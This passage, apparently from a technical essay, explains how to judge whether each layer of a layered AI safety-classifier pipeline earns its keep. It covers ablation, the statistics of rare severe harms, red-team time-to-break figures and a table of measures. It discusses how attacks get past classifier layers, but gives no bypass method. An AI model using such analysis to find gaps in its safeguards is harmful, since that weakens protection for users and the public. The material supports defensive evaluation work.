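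Layers can also act as backups against new kinds of attack. GuardChain's GPU stage raised F1 by only 0.002 on familiar attacks, but by 0.138 on unfamiliar ones, where it caught another 397 of the 3,196. It could have caught many more, but 2,307 attacks never reached it because the CPU classifier had confidently cleared them. Sending every prompt to the GPU model would have cost $6.80 per million instead of $3.58, and the model could then have wrongly flagged any of the harmless prompts.

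### Rare and severe harms

For the worst harms, a layer may be worth keeping even if it has no unique catches in testing. Suppose a layer looks for requests for help with biological weapons, and in 1,000 independent tests it catches nothing that the other layers miss. Its true rate of unique catches could still be as high as about 0.3%. If the service receives 20 such requests a year, removing the layer could add up to 0.06 leaks a year, or about one every 17 years.

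If the operator considers one such leak as bad as a million false blocks, 0.06 leaks are as bad as 60,000 false blocks. A layer that causes 10,000 false blocks a year could then prevent anywhere from none to six times as much harm as it causes. The operator would need 6,000 independent tests without a unique catch to bring the upper limit down to the equivalent of 10,000 false blocks.

An ordinary test set can also fail to show whether a layer adds anything. If the other layers stop all 1,000 attacks in the set, the layer under review has no chance to make a unique catch. Red-teamers can instead look for attacks that beat the other layers and test the layer on those. If it misses all 50 independent attacks they find, it probably catches fewer than 6% of such attacks, which is much stronger evidence against it than the 1,000 attacks the other layers stopped.

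Operators can also compare how long red-teamers take to break the pipeline with and without the layer. Against Anthropic's first system, red-teamers estimated that they took an average of 27 hours to find each of four strategies that got all eight questions answered. The only such strategy against the exchange classifier took 100 hours to find, but a single case is weak evidence.

Counting successful attacks is harder when they are rare. Testers would need about 4.7 million queries against each version of the system to have an 80% chance of detecting that removing a layer had raised the vulnerability rate from 5 to 10 per million queries. The campaign against the newest system consisted of 198,000 queries over about 1,700 hours.

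Other results that count against a layer can take less effort to obtain. Constant substitution may show that the layer's verdicts rarely change the outcome. The layer may miss planted cases in live use, or the remaining layers may do as well as the full pipeline once the operator retunes them to the same number of false blocks. The operator should decide in advance which results would lead to removal. Otherwise, the operator can cite the possibility of a catastrophe to justify any layer, including one that does nothing, while false blocks and delays accumulate.

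### Choosing a measure

| What the operator wants to know | Measure |
|---|---|
| Is the layer running, and how much work does it create for reviewers? | Counts of runs, flags and blocked inputs |
| How well does the layer detect harm by itself? | Solo catch rate and false alarm rate on labelled cases |
| What would leak if this layer went and the others stayed? | Leave-one-out ablation, or unique catches if the layers don't influence one another |
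| Is the layer the best use of the false blocks it causes? | Leave-one-out ablation after retuning the other layers to the same total |
| Can two layers go? | Ablation of both together |
| Do a routed layer's verdicts affect the outcome? | Constant substitution |
| Could a better model help in a routed layer's position? | The number of harmless cases that reach the layer and that its "harmless" verdict would release |
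| Do two layers miss the same cases? | Joint miss rate on identical inputs |
| How should teams share the credit or the bill? | Shapley shares |
| How much harm gets past every layer? | A random audit of traffic that passed |
| What would a new layer add to live traffic? | Shadow mode, with labels for what only the new layer flags |
| How do users and attackers react to the layer? | Random bypass for minor harms, or a randomised introduction of a new layer |
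| What is the layer worth as a backup? | Its extra catches with the other layer on and off, weighted by how often the other layer fails |
| Does the layer slow down a determined attacker? | Adaptive attacks on the whole pipeline, with and without the layer |
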